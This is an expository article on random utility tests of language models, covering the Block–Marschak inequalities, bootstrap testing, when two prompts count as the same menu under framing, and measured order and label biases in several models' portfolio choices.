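# Menu identity and framing invariance in random utility tests of language models

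## What does a random utility test assume about the menu?

A random utility test checks statistically whether variation in choices is compatible with orderly preferences. People, animals and computer programs often pick one thing from a set on one occasion and another thing from the same set on the next. Under the random utility model, which Block and Marschak developed around 1960, the chooser has a complete ranking of the options on every occasion. The ranking can differ between occasions, but the probability of each ranking stays fixed. Researchers now run the test on large language models because firms have begun to use these models as shopping agents and as substitutes for survey respondents.

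Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, told two language models to act as a shopper buying an Apple Watch. Each request gave a numbered list of watches, drawn from a stock of 18, with their size, colour, strap and price. The model had to reply with only one number, and could not declare a tie, choose none or ask for more information. Each model answered 2,000 times for every set of watches. Suppose, as an invented example, that one set holds watches a, b and c, and that a model picks a 1,000 times, b 600 times and c 400 times. Those shares alone are consistent with random utility, because any three shares that add up to one fit some mixture of rankings. The test can detect a violation only when the same watches also appear in other sets, such as a and b without c.

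### Rankings and choice probabilities

An *alternative* is something the chooser can pick. In the invented example, each watch is an alternative, and it remains the same alternative whatever its number in the list. A *menu* is the set of alternatives offered in one choice. The choice probability p(x|A) is the chance that the chooser picks alternative x from menu A. In the example, p(a|abc) is 0.50, where "abc" means the menu of all three watches.

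A *random utility model* (RUM) is a single probability distribution over strict rankings of all the alternatives that gives the choice probabilities for every menu. For any menu A, p(x|A) equals the total probability of the rankings that place x above everything else in A, and the distribution itself does not depend on A. The word "utility" comes from an equivalent description in which each alternative has a randomly varying value and the chooser picks the alternative with the highest value. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, credits Block and Marschak with proving that, under specified conditions, such random values exist if and only if a distribution over rankings does.

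A language model receives a menu only as text, in the *prompt* that an experimenter sends. The model processes the prompt as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. With some models, an experimenter can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) had models answer "1" or "2" and rescaled the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to one. This gives a choice probability with no sampling error, but only for one prompt, and Song and colleagues report that it changes with the format of the question.

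### What one distribution of rankings rules out

The simplest restriction is *regularity*, which means that adding an alternative to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one already on it. To prove this, let B be a menu inside a larger menu A, and let x belong to both. The probability of choosing x from A, p(x|A), is the total probability of the rankings that put x above the rest of A. Each of these rankings also puts x above the rest of B, so p(x|A) ≤ p(x|B).

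Suppose the model that picked watch a in 50% of its answers from abc picks it in only 40% of its answers from ab. The rankings with a on top have a total probability of 50%, and all of them put a above b. Watch a should therefore beat b at least 50% of the time, so no distribution over rankings can fit both sets of answers.

Regularity is one case of a longer list of restrictions, the *Block–Marschak inequalities*. Let X be the set of all alternatives. For every menu D and every x in D,

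Σ (−1)^|E∖D| · p(x|E) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all menus E that contain D, including D itself, and |E∖D| is the number of alternatives that E has and D lacks. The formula looks opaque, but under a RUM each sum is the probability of a definite event: x beats everything else in D and loses to everything outside D. A negative sum would be a negative probability.

With three alternatives the sums for the two-item menus recover the whole distribution, ranking by ranking. Keep p(a|abc) = 0.50, p(b|abc) = 0.30 and p(c|abc) = 0.20, and suppose that the choices from pairs are p(a|ab) = 0.60, p(a|ac) = 0.70 and p(b|bc) = 0.55. Then:

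- a above b above c: p(b|bc) − p(b|abc) = 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25
- a above c above b: p(c|bc) − p(c|abc) = 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25
- b above a above c: p(a|ac) − p(a|abc) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20
- b above c above a: p(c|ac) − p(c|abc) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10
- c above a above b: p(a|ab) − p(a|abc) = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10
- c above b above a: p(b|ab) − p(b|abc) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10

The first line works because a ranking in which b is chosen from bc but not from abc must have a at the top. All six numbers are non-negative and add up to one, so exactly one RUM fits these choices. If p(a|ab) is lowered to 0.40, as in the violation above, the ranking "c above a above b" would need a probability of −0.10.

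The remaining six of the twelve sums add no new constraints. Three are the probabilities p(a|abc), p(b|abc) and p(c|abc). The other three give the chance that each alternative comes last. For a, this is 1 − p(a|ab) − p(a|ac) + p(a|abc) = 0.20, which is the sum of the fourth and sixth lines. So with three alternatives, the model requires only regularity.

With four options, choice probabilities can satisfy regularity and still not come from a random utility model (RUM). Suppose p(a|ab) = 0.50, p(a|abc) = p(a|abd) = 0.40 and p(a|abcd) = 0.20. The probability of a falls each time the menu grows, as regularity requires, but the Block–Marschak sum for a in the menu ab is 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.20 = −0.10, and a RUM requires it to be at least zero. If the data cover all menus, checking every Block–Marschak inequality is enough to determine whether the probabilities come from a RUM. *Dynamic Random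 Choice* (2021) credits Block and Marschak with showing that every RUM satisfies the inequalities, and Falmagne (1978) and Barberá and Pattanaik (1986) with showing that any choice probabilities that satisfy them come from a RUM.

Many experiments use pairs only, and then regularity has nothing to compare. Write p(a over b) for p(a|ab). For three alternatives the exact condition is

1 ≤ p(a over b) + p(b over c) + p(c over a) ≤ 2.

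Any strict ranking of a, b and c makes either one or two of the comparisons "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" true, because making all three true or all three false would create a circle. Random utility probabilities are averages over such rankings, so the probabilities of the three comparisons must add up to between 1 and 2. Probabilities of 0.8 for each add up to 2.4 and fail. Song and colleagues write the condition as a "triangle inequality", p(a over b) + p(b over c) − p(a over c) ≤ 1 for all triples, and note that it is complete for pairwise choices among up to five alternatives. Beyond five, further inequalities are needed, and nobody has a convenient full list of them.

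Choices can vary a great deal and still satisfy the condition. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of decision making after brain injury, applied the same inequalities to choices among five items, with up to 15 choices per pair. A RUM allows preferences to be both unstable and transitive, as the title describes.

### From frequencies to a p-value

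Observed choice frequencies carry sampling error. A chooser whose true probabilities sit at the edge of what a RUM allows will often produce frequencies that fall slightly outside that range. The tester therefore needs to know how far outside the frequencies must fall to count as evidence against a RUM.

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, built the test that most later work starts from. They wrote it for household budgets, where the menu is everything a household can afford at given prices, but the steps carry over to finite menus. The tester first estimates the choice probabilities by the observed frequencies and stacks them in one long vector p̂. The next step is to find the closest vector that a RUM could generate. Let R be a matrix with one column per ranking, each column recording what a chooser with that ranking would pick from every menu.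 The test statistic is

J = N · min (p̂ − Rν)′ Ω (p̂ − Rν), over all weights ν ≥ 0,

where N is the number of observations and Ω is a diagonal matrix of positive weights. If p̂ is itself consistent with a RUM, J is zero and the test cannot reject. Otherwise J measures the squared distance to the consistent set, scaled by the size of the sample.

In the last step, the *bootstrap*, the tester resamples the data many times to see how large J tends to get by chance when the RUM is true. Plain resampling would build the violation into the benchmark, because the resampled frequencies would scatter around p̂, which already lies outside the consistent set. Kitamura and Stoye shift the resampled frequencies so that they scatter around a nearby point that satisfies the model. They also tighten the consistent set slightly so that restrictions that barely hold count as binding, because the behaviour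 of J near the edge depends on which restrictions bind. The p-value is the share of resampled J values at least as large as the observed one.

Estimated choices can lie outside the set that a RUM allows without their distance from it being statistically significant, as in the British household spending data that Kitamura and Stoye analyse.

For a long time, computational demands limited these tests to a small number of alternatives. Eighteen watches have 18! strict rankings, about 6.4 quadrillion, and R needs a column for each distinct pattern of choices they produce. Chang and colleagues instead use the Block–Marschak inequalities, of which there are about 2.4 million for 18 alternatives. These inequalities require choice probabilities for every menu, but the watch study covered only 8,807 of some 262,000. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the missing probabilities as unknowns and look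 for the RUM-consistent vector closest to the data on the observed menus, allowing the unknowns to take any values that reduce the distance. Their bootstrap also differs from the original because it uses a "numerical delta method", which re-solves the distance problem after small shifts of the estimates, but it still compares an observed distance with simulated ones.

### Two stronger conditions

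Some properties that people associate with rational choice go beyond the RUM, and a chooser can violate them without failing the test.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the rule that the odds between two alternatives ignore the rest of the menu: p(a|A)/p(b|A) is the same in every menu that contains both. The logit model, the workhorse of applied demand analysis, has this property, because it gives each alternative a fixed positive weight and makes choice probabilities proportional to the weights. A RUM need not have it. Let b and b* be the same watch in two colours. On half of all occasions the shopper ranks a first; on the other half both colours come above a, and the order of the colours is always a coin flip. From the menu ab the odds of a against b are 1 to 1. Add b*, and a keeps its 0.50 while b drops to 0.25, so the odds become 2 to 1. IIA fails although a distribution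 over rankings generated every choice. (The name causes trouble. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, use it for a rule about deterministic choice whose probabilistic counterpart is regularity. A failure of "IIA" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.)

*Strong stochastic transitivity* is a condition on choices between pairs. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. The weak version requires only that a beat c at least half the time. Dohmen and Gerasimou list both among the implications of random utility and tie them to models in which each alternative has a fixed value plus a random error. Strong stochastic transitivity follows in these models if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every alternative,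 but random utility models in general do not imply it.

A mixture of rankings is a RUM by construction, but it can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. For example, a mixture could give probability 1/3 to each of the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Then a beats b in the first and third rankings, b beats c in the first and second, and c beats a in the second and third. Each of p(a over b), p(b over c) and p(c over a) is therefore 2/3, so the majority choices form a cycle. The three probabilities still satisfy the condition for pairs, since they add up to exactly 2, its upper limit.

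Choices can also respect weak stochastic transitivity when no RUM fits them. Let p(a over b) = 0.9, p(b over c) = 0.9 and p(a over c) = 0.5. The majorities are transitive, but p(a over b) + p(b over c) + p(c over a) = 2.3, which is above the RUM limit of 2. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, apply the two criteria separately because they are different ideas of what it means for variable choices to be transitive. A cycle of majorities in a language model's answers may be interesting in its own right, but it does not by itself amount to a failed random utility test.

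### The two premises

All of the inequalities compare probabilities across menus, and those comparisons rest on two premises that the arithmetic takes for granted.

One assumption is that the choices recorded under menu A were made from A. In household data, prices and spending define the menu. In the watch study, the menu is the set of watches the researchers say a prompt contains, and they record every ordering of the same list under the same menu. In the earlier example with three watches, suppose a faulty script leaves out the price of a in half of the prompts for ab. The model picks a 60% of the time when the prompt includes its price and 20% of the time when it does not. Combined, the answers give p(a|ab) = 0.40, against p(a|abc) = 0.50 from prompts that all included the price. These are the same numbers as in the earlier regularity violation. But if the unpriced watch counts as a fourth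 alternative, one fixed distribution over rankings could have produced every answer, so the violation comes from recording two different menus as one.

The test also assumes that the same probabilities over rankings apply to all menus. Kitamura and Stoye include this in the definition of the model but treat it carefully, because households decide how much to spend, and heavy spenders may have different tastes. Someone testing a language model assigns the menus, which avoids that problem, but the probabilities may still differ between menus shown at different times. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback, and nearly twice as many of them chose like consistent utility maximisers in the last round as in the first. If all the pairs had come early and all the larger menus late, a change over time would have looked like an effect of the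 menu. This can happen with language models even if they do not learn. Song and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because providers update the systems behind a model's name, so the same version may answer differently later.

A researcher may also be looking for a failure of constancy. In choice overload, for example, people retreat to a default option as the menu grows, which raises the default's probability and breaks regularity. Chang and colleagues reanalyse pilot data from a choice overload experiment with 25 alternatives, where the test does not reject (p = 0.139). The tester in such a study hopes to detect a menu's effect on how people choose, not an error such as a script dropping a price.

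A random utility test can reject a set of choice probabilities only if the same distribution over rankings applies to every menu and some alternatives appear in more than one menu. If each menu could have its own distribution, any choice probabilities would fit, because for every menu one can pick a distribution that ranks each alternative first exactly as often as the chooser took it. If every prompt counted as a separate menu, with alternatives that occur nowhere else, there would be no probabilities to compare across menus. The tester therefore has to declare that watch a in one prompt is the same alternative as watch a in another. The inequalities cannot check that declaration, because it determines which numbers go into them.

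## When do two prompts offer a language model the same menu?

Suppose a tester wants to know how a model chooses between two couriers. Courier a charges £4 a parcel and delivers 90% of parcels on time. Courier b charges £7 and delivers 98% on time. The tester sends this prompt:

> You need to send a parcel.
> 1. £4, 90% of parcels arrive on time
> 2. £7, 98% of parcels arrive on time
> Which do you prefer? Reply with only the number.

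The tester could also have written it in any of these ways:

- Reordered: the £7 courier comes first and takes the number 1.
- Relabelled: "K" and "Q" replace "1" and "2".
- As a table: price and punctuality get a column each.
- Paraphrased: "You pay £4, and nine parcels in ten arrive on time."
- In loss wording: "£4, 10% of parcels arrive late" and "£7, 2% of parcels arrive late".
- With a marked default: "Courier 1 will collect the parcel unless you choose otherwise."
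- With an added role: "You send blood samples for a hospital."
- With a changed question: "Which would you recommend?"

Few people would say that relabeling the options K and Q creates a new menu, or expect a hospital to choose a courier the way a hobbyist does. The cases in between are harder to classify, and choice theorists disagree about several of them.

### Choice with frames

In standard theory, a function c assigns a chosen alternative c(A) to every menu A, so a choice depends only on the menu. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) replace this function with an *extended choice function*, which assigns a chosen alternative c(A, f) to every pair of a menu A and a frame f. The frame might be the order of a list, the option a shop has preselected, or the number of advertisements for each product.

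Their examples show how a chooser with fixed tastes can still respond to the frame. One chooser reads down a list and takes the first alternative that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If any courier with at least 85% punctuality is good enough, this chooser takes a from the original prompt and b from the reordered one. Another chooser values b at 10 and a at 9, and adds a bonus of 2 to the default. This chooser picks b when there is no default, but picks a when a is the default, because the bonus raises its score to 11.

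Language models choose probabilistically, so we write p(x|A, f) for the probability that a model chooses x from menu A under frame f. Framing invariance means that p(x|A, f) = p(x|A, g) for any two frames f and g. When it holds, the tester can drop the frame and write p(x|A), the form used in the Block–Marschak inequalities.

When invariance fails, a tester who leaves the frame out of the data can lose much of the information in the choices. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser who multiplies each product's value by the number of its advertisements and picks the product with the highest result. Any product can win with enough advertising, so an observer who records only menus and choices will eventually see every product chosen from every menu that includes it, and will learn nothing about how the chooser values the products.

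A test that compares menus also needs frames that apply to more than one menu. In Salant and Rubinstein's list model, the frame is an ordering of all the alternatives in the study, and each menu inherits its order from that. "Cheapest first" is such a frame because the tester can use it to order two couriers or ten, but "Courier b stands third" doesn't qualify because a menu of two has no third position.

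### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as observable information that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but affects the choice anyway. The tester has to judge whether a difference in order or wording is irrelevant in this sense, but cannot assume before seeing the data that it affects the model's choices.

The notation c(A, f) doesn't help with that judgement, because f can stand for anything. Salant and Rubinstein illustrate this with a matchmaker who has to pick a man from the set A for a particular woman f. A sensible matchmaker picks different men for different women. The problem can be written as (A, f), but the woman is not a frame, because matching the same man to two different women produces two different outcomes. The hospital role in the courier example is not a frame either. Late blood samples may be useless, so the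 role changes what each courier is worth.

The tester has to make a similar judgement about the alternatives. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a person who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked alphabetically. The person ignores what is in the files and always takes the top one, so they choose A. An observer mistakenly concludes that they prefer candidate A.

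Suppose a language model always answers "1". If the tester always lists three couriers in the order a, b, c, the model will choose a from every menu that contains it, and b from the menu with only b and c. The ranking a > b > c fits these choices perfectly, although the model has shown no sign of comparing couriers. If the alternatives were positions in the list, the same choices would fit a constant preference for the first position. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that there is often "no objective specification of the outcome space", so the tester has to decide that the alternatives are couriers and not positions.

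The literature on framing offers at least four criteria for making such decisions.

### The same outcomes

Under the simplest criterion, two prompts offer the same menu if their alternatives lead to the same set of results. This criterion works best for a software agent whose choices are carried out. For example, if "1" in the original prompt and "2" in the reordered prompt both book the £4 courier, the tester can confirm this by reading the booking code, without a theory of language.

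The criterion fails when a prompt leaves out relevant information. If the tester deletes the punctuality figures, the bookings stay the same but the choice problem changes, because a reader who sees only "£4" and "£7" has good reason to take the cheaper courier. Many studies also have no outcomes to compare, because they only ask a model to imagine that it is shopping. In those studies, the tester can compare only descriptions of outcomes.

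### Logically equivalent descriptions

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. In a 1982 passage quoted in *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016), Kenneth Arrow treated it as an elementary part of rationality that a choice depends on the set of opportunities and not on how the set is described. He called this *extensionality*, after the principle in logic that swapping expressions that refer to the same thing doesn't change whether a sentence is true.

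This criterion is attractive because, as Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* points out, a tester can normally tell whether two descriptions are logically equivalent by inspecting them, without studying the chooser.

Judging by inspection whether two prompts are equivalent still requires care. "90% of parcels arrive on time" is equivalent to "10% of parcels arrive late" only if the courier never loses a parcel. The best-known framing experiment has a similar gap. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance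 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second.

"200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. When Kühberger (1995) spelled out both numbers, the framing effect disappeared, and Mandel (2014) argued that people read the sentence as "at least 200". In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt that this reading explains much, because framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where "at least" is not a natural interpretation. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether two sentences are logically equivalent even after studying them for decades.

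Logical equivalence is sometimes too strict a criterion. Adding "It is Tuesday" to the courier prompt produces a description that isn't logically equivalent to the original, though nobody would want to count it as a new menu. Relabelling is a smaller problem. "Courier 1 costs £4" is true in the original prompt and false in the reordered one, so the tester has to translate each number into the courier it stands for before comparing the two.

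The more serious objection is that the criterion can also be too lenient, because a listener may infer something from how a thing is described beyond the description's literal content.

### The same information

A cup filled to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people tend to say "half empty" when the cup was full before, so a listener who hears that phrase learns something about the cup's past. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. If the listener can infer something relevant, the speaker's wording has leaked information.

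The argument is a short piece of probability. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, consider a speaker who can use description "A" or description "B", and some background fact C that matters to the listener. If the speaker is more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | speaker says "A") > P(C | speaker says "B").

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all couriers are more punctual than most, and that people describe these couriers by their on-time rate 80% of the time and by their late rate 20% of the time. For the other couriers, the figures are 40% and 60%. A listener who hears a courier's on-time rate should then put the chance that it is more punctual than most at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or about 67%. A listener who hears the late rate should put it at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. Both listeners know the same percentage about the courier,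 but the choice of description gives them different evidence about how it compares with others.

Sher and McKenzie accept that if "A" and "B" are logically equivalent, the same conclusions follow from both. But they point out that no experimenter can give a participant the bare fact A. The participant learns that *the speaker said "A"*, which is not logically equivalent to the fact that the speaker said "B".

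Their experiments found both halves of the mechanism. To study speakers, they had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of participants gave the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on the die, but only 36% did if it was the common one. People tended to mention whatever was more frequent than they had expected. To study listeners, they gave participants a full cup and an empty cup and had them pour water from one to the other. Participants asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to hand over the one that had started full.

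Information equivalence handles defaults well. Marking one courier as the default does not change any courier's price or punctuality, but it may amount to a recommendation, and McKenzie and colleagues cite evidence that people take it as one. Someone who follows the default because it looks like advice has responded to a real difference between the prompts.

The criterion sets no obvious limit on which differences between prompts matter, because any feature of a prompt could leak information. For example, a reader may suspect that the writer put the best courier first, or that the label "A" is a grade. Grüne-Yanoff objects that Sher and McKenzie give no general account of when a listener is entitled to infer something from the speaker's wording. Their criterion works for a particular experiment once someone has studied how speakers behave in that setting, which takes far more work than inspecting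 two sentences.

Whether a frame is informative also depends on whether the speaker and listener are cooperating. In Leong (2018), cooperating speakers chose informative frames, and their listeners drew inferences from them. Competing speakers did not choose frames this way. The loss wording in the courier prompt could therefore be informative from a colleague but not from a rival.

McKenzie and colleagues add that the leaked information must also justify the listener's choice. In the disease problem both programmes receive the same wording, so it is unclear why "saved" should favour the certain one. They consider the relevance of information leakage to such problems not well established. The courier prompt is similar because the loss wording applies to both couriers. If a model switches from a to b when "on time" becomes "late", a tester who calls the switch sensible has to explain what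 information in the new wording favours b.

These experiments tested people. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could have picked up the same patterns in how they choose their words. It could also associate "late" with bad things. Either would produce the same switch in choices. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same two explanations for why people rate ground beef more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". "Lean" may have more pleasant associations, or listeners may infer that beef is usually less lean.

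### No reason to choose differently

According to Grüne-Yanoff, the philosopher John Broome (1991) puts two outcomes in the same class if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. By this standard, two prompts offer the same menu when no difference between them gives the chooser a reason to choose differently.

This criterion works for the cases that logical equivalence handles poorly. Adding "It is Tuesday" doesn't change the menu, because the day of the week has no bearing on which courier is better. The hospital role does change it, because a late delivery becomes more serious, and that affects which courier is better.

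The criterion can also explain why an alternative might change when the rest of the menu does. In Amartya Sen's 1993 example, a guest would accept an acquaintance's offer of tea over going home, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu raises the probability of going home, which would break regularity if tea were the same alternative in both menus. But the guest learns something about the host from the second offer, and this makes tea with the host less attractive. Tea with this knowledge is then a different alternative from tea without it, so regularity does not apply. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) offers a general framework for explaining context-dependent choices by the chooser's reasons.

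Grüne-Yanoff objects that Broome's criterion is circular when the aim is to explain what rationality requires. To use it to test whether a set of choices is coherent, the tester must already know which differences it is rational to care about. Michael Bacharach, whom Grüne-Yanoff quotes, thought that no theory of rational choice could itself settle this, because the answer depends on how the theorist "cuts up the world".

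Testing a language model also raises the problem of whose reasons count. A prompt that sets a goal, such as getting blood samples to a laboratory, provides a standard for judging differences, while "Which do you prefer?" does not. One tester may think the words "late" and "on time" rightly draw attention to different concerns, and another may think only the percentages matter.

Kahneman and Tversky eventually held that the chooser should consider both versions of a problem and decide whether the differences justify different choices, as Kahneman wrote in a preface from 2000. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that choosers agree with the experimenters as often as this approach assumed. They cite Frisch (1993), who studied people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording. Depending on the experiment, between 47% and 69% of them said afterwards that the two versions should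 be treated the same.

A tester could likewise show a model both courier prompts and ask whether the difference matters. But this would require another prompt, and the model's answer might change with that prompt's order or wording. The answer would be useful evidence about the model, but it could not settle what counts as the same menu.

### The courier prompts compared

Each row of the table compares the original courier prompt with one changed version. "Same" means the two prompts offer the same menu under the criterion in that column.

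| Change | Outcomes | Logical content | Information | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Same | Same, once numbers are matched to couriers | Same, unless the order looks like a ranking | Same |
| Relabelling | Same | Same, once labels are matched to couriers | Same, unless the labels look like grades | Same |
| List to table | Same | Same, if every figure survives | Same | Same |
| Paraphrase | Same | Same, if the facts are exactly preserved | Usually same | Usually same |
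| "On time" to "late" | Same | Same, if no parcels go missing | May differ | Disputed |
| Marked default | Same, if the model must answer | Different | Different, if it looks like advice | Different, if it is good advice |
| Hospital role | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| "Prefer" to "recommend" | Different, if someone acts on the advice | Different | Different | Different |

The criteria largely agree about the first four changes, provided that the tester takes care not to change the information in the prompt. Putting the "best value" first, or using labels such as "gold" and "bronze", would add information that plain numbers do not. A paraphrase can easily alter a fact. For example, "Most parcels arrive on time" is true of both couriers but hides the difference between them.

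They also agree that the hospital role and the changed question matter, for different reasons. The role changes the consequences of a late parcel, and so changes the alternatives. "Which would you recommend?" keeps the same couriers but poses a different choice problem, because a good adviser thinks about someone else's budget and deadlines. Menu identity requires both the same alternatives and the same problem, so choices made under the two questions should not be grouped under one menu. A role such as "You are a helpful assistant" does not change the consequences of a late parcel, and a tester could reasonably declare it a frame.

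The disputes are about loss wording and defaults. Salant and Rubinstein use the default as a standard example of a frame, while McKenzie and colleagues treat it as a possible recommendation. Both can be right about different prompts. A default is evidence about the couriers if a knowledgeable colleague chose it, but not if the prompt explains that software picked it at random.

### Too many menus, or too few

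If a tester tried to avoid these judgements by treating every prompt as a separate menu with its own alternatives, the test would have nothing to compare across menus.

To see how this hides a violation, add a third courier, c, and suppose that the model chooses a in 40% of its answers from ab and in 50% of its answers from abc. This breaks regularity. Now suppose someone argues that courier a in a list of two is not the same alternative as courier a in a list of three. There are then five alternatives: a₂ and b₂ in the pair, and a₃, b₃ and c₃ in the trio. One can build a distribution over rankings of all five that fits the data exactly:

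1. Put a₂ above b₂ with probability 0.40, and b₂ above a₂ otherwise.
2. Independently, order a₃, b₃ and c₃ so that each comes top as often as the model chose it from the trio.
3. Place the whole pair above the whole trio.

No menu contains alternatives from both groups, so the order of the groups never affects a choice. The same construction works for any number of prompts and any choice frequencies, so no data could violate a random utility model.

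Splitting alternatives is sometimes justified, as it is for the guest who is offered cocaine. But someone can always invent a split after seeing a violation. Broome's criterion guards against this by requiring a reason why it would be rational to care about the difference. The host's cocaine use is such a reason. The presence of three couriers on the list would be one only if someone could explain what a reader can learn about courier a from a longer list.

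McKenzie and colleagues note that the options on a menu can leak information, just as wording can. This sometimes explains why regularity fails. Suppose that courier c charges £6 and delivers only 80% of parcels on time. Nobody should choose c, since a is cheaper and more punctual. But a reader who knows little about couriers may infer from c that a is good value by the standards of the market, and so may choose a more often when c is on the menu, which violates regularity.

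The opposite mistake is to treat too many prompts as the same menu, which makes a sensible response to different information look incoherent. Suppose a tester copies prompts from a delivery website that marks its recommended courier as the default whenever it lists three or more. The model chooses courier a from a pair 45% of the time, but 60% of the time when a third courier is added and a is marked as the default. If the tester has declared the default to be a frame, these figures violate regularity. But the website recommended a only in the trio, and a person with stable tastes might respond to that recommendation in the same way.

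The tester can prevent some of these problems by putting the missing information into every prompt. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and others (2017) in which people judged a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". The wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they knew how often a typical player scores and had less need to infer it from the wording. The courier prompts could state the usual price and on-time rate in the market. If loss wording or an extra courier affected the model's choices only because the model inferred these figures from it, stating them should shrink the effect.

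### What to declare before collecting data

The tester should first write down what identifies an alternative. For the couriers, this could be price and on-time rate, with a key that maps each reply to a or b for every order and set of labels. Any other detail, such as the courier's name or the colour of its vans, should either stay out of the prompts or appear on the list of frames.

The declaration should also specify the choice problem, which includes the question, any role or goal, the background facts in the prompt, and what happens after the model replies. These should stay the same across all menus in a test. A tester interested in both preferences and recommendations can run two tests, each with its own distribution over rankings.

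Every feature that will vary within a menu needs a rule that applies to all menus, such as an ordering of the full set of couriers. For each feature, the tester should state which criterion makes it irrelevant and the best objection to calling it irrelevant. Order, for example, affects neither the outcomes nor the logical content, but it might look like a ranking. The tester could answer that objection by adding a sentence that says the order is random.

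Researchers will still disagree about whether some features of a prompt are frames or change the choice problem. The tester can keep these features constant, or can vary them and commit in advance to reporting the results under both interpretations. For example, if a RUM is rejected only when the default is treated as a frame, readers who think the default was advice can discount the rejection.

Testers should declare which prompts offer the same menu before they see the results, because afterward they can easily revise the declaration to suit the conclusion they wanted. After a rejection, a tester who hoped for coherent preferences can decide that the loss wording conveyed information, while one who hoped for incoherence can treat a difference between two prompts as only a matter of wording. If the complete prompt is saved with each reply, other researchers can sort the same data under a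 different declaration and check whether the result still holds.

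## How much do order, labels and wording move the choices of current models?

By 2024, researchers had established that language models' answers depend on the order of the options in a prompt. Several studies from 2026 measure how much order and wording matter when the choice is a matter of preference, with no correct answer. The effects vary greatly in size, even within one model. Some models pick the same letter almost every time when two options are identical, but order has no visible effect on them when one option is clearly better.

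### Choosing between identical options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, labeled A and B. Each prompt gave the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations (how widely the returns vary, a measure of risk), and the model had to reply with one letter. Seven models were *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internal numbers. The other five were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the twelve reasoned at length before answering, and some were already old when the study ran in June 2026, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

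To isolate the effect of presentation, Buchanan and Foster used placebo menus, in which both options are the same portfolio. They made 170 portfolios by combining 17 expected returns with 10 standard deviations. Since neither option is better, a model that regularly picks A over B must be responding to the letter or to the option's place in the list.

They measured this with a *reflexivity index*. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from a *logit score*. Buchanan and Foster kept the sampling setting called temperature at 1. At that setting, the gap between the scores of two tokens is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. The index is

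2 / (1 + exp(|gap|)),

where the gap is the score of A minus the score of B. If the gap is zero, the index is 1. A gap of 1 makes one letter about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and the index drops to 0.54. A gap of 7.6 makes one letter about 2,000 times as likely, and the index is 0.001.

The index also equals one minus the difference between the two choice probabilities, counting only answers of A or B. An average index can therefore be converted into the average share of answers that went to the favoured letter, shown in the third column below. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

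| Model | Reflexivity | Share for favoured letter | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 58% | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 60% | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 87% | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 96% | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96% | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | over 99% | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.301 |
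| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | over 99% | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | over 99% | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | over 99% | 0.987 | 0.802 |

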